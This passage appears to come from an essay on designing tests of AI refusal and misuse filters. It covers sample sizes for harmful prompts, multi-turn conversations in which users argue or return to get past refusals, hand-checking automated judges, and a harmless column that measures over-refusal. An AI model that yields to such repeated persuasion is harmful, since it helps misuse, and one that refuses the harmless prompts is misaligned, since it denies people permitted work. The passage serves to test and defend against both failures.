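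The harmful column needs far more prompts than the harmless one, because even rare successes matter. If none of n independent attempts gets an answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 attempts. Sending 15 prompts 200 times each would be much less informative, because the attempts would cover only 15 subjects. The developer would have to keep the prompts and any harmful answers secure and publish only the rates.

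Some test conversations should be longer than one exchange. Tang and colleagues point out that existing refusal tests usually stop after one message, so they can't capture what happens when a user explains, argues or comes back later. People should also check a sample of the labels by hand, especially for partial answers, where automated judges make most of their mistakes.

Anthropic could soon have a use for such a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If Anthropic set a target for each column before running the test, it couldn't count a stricter threshold as a better filter.
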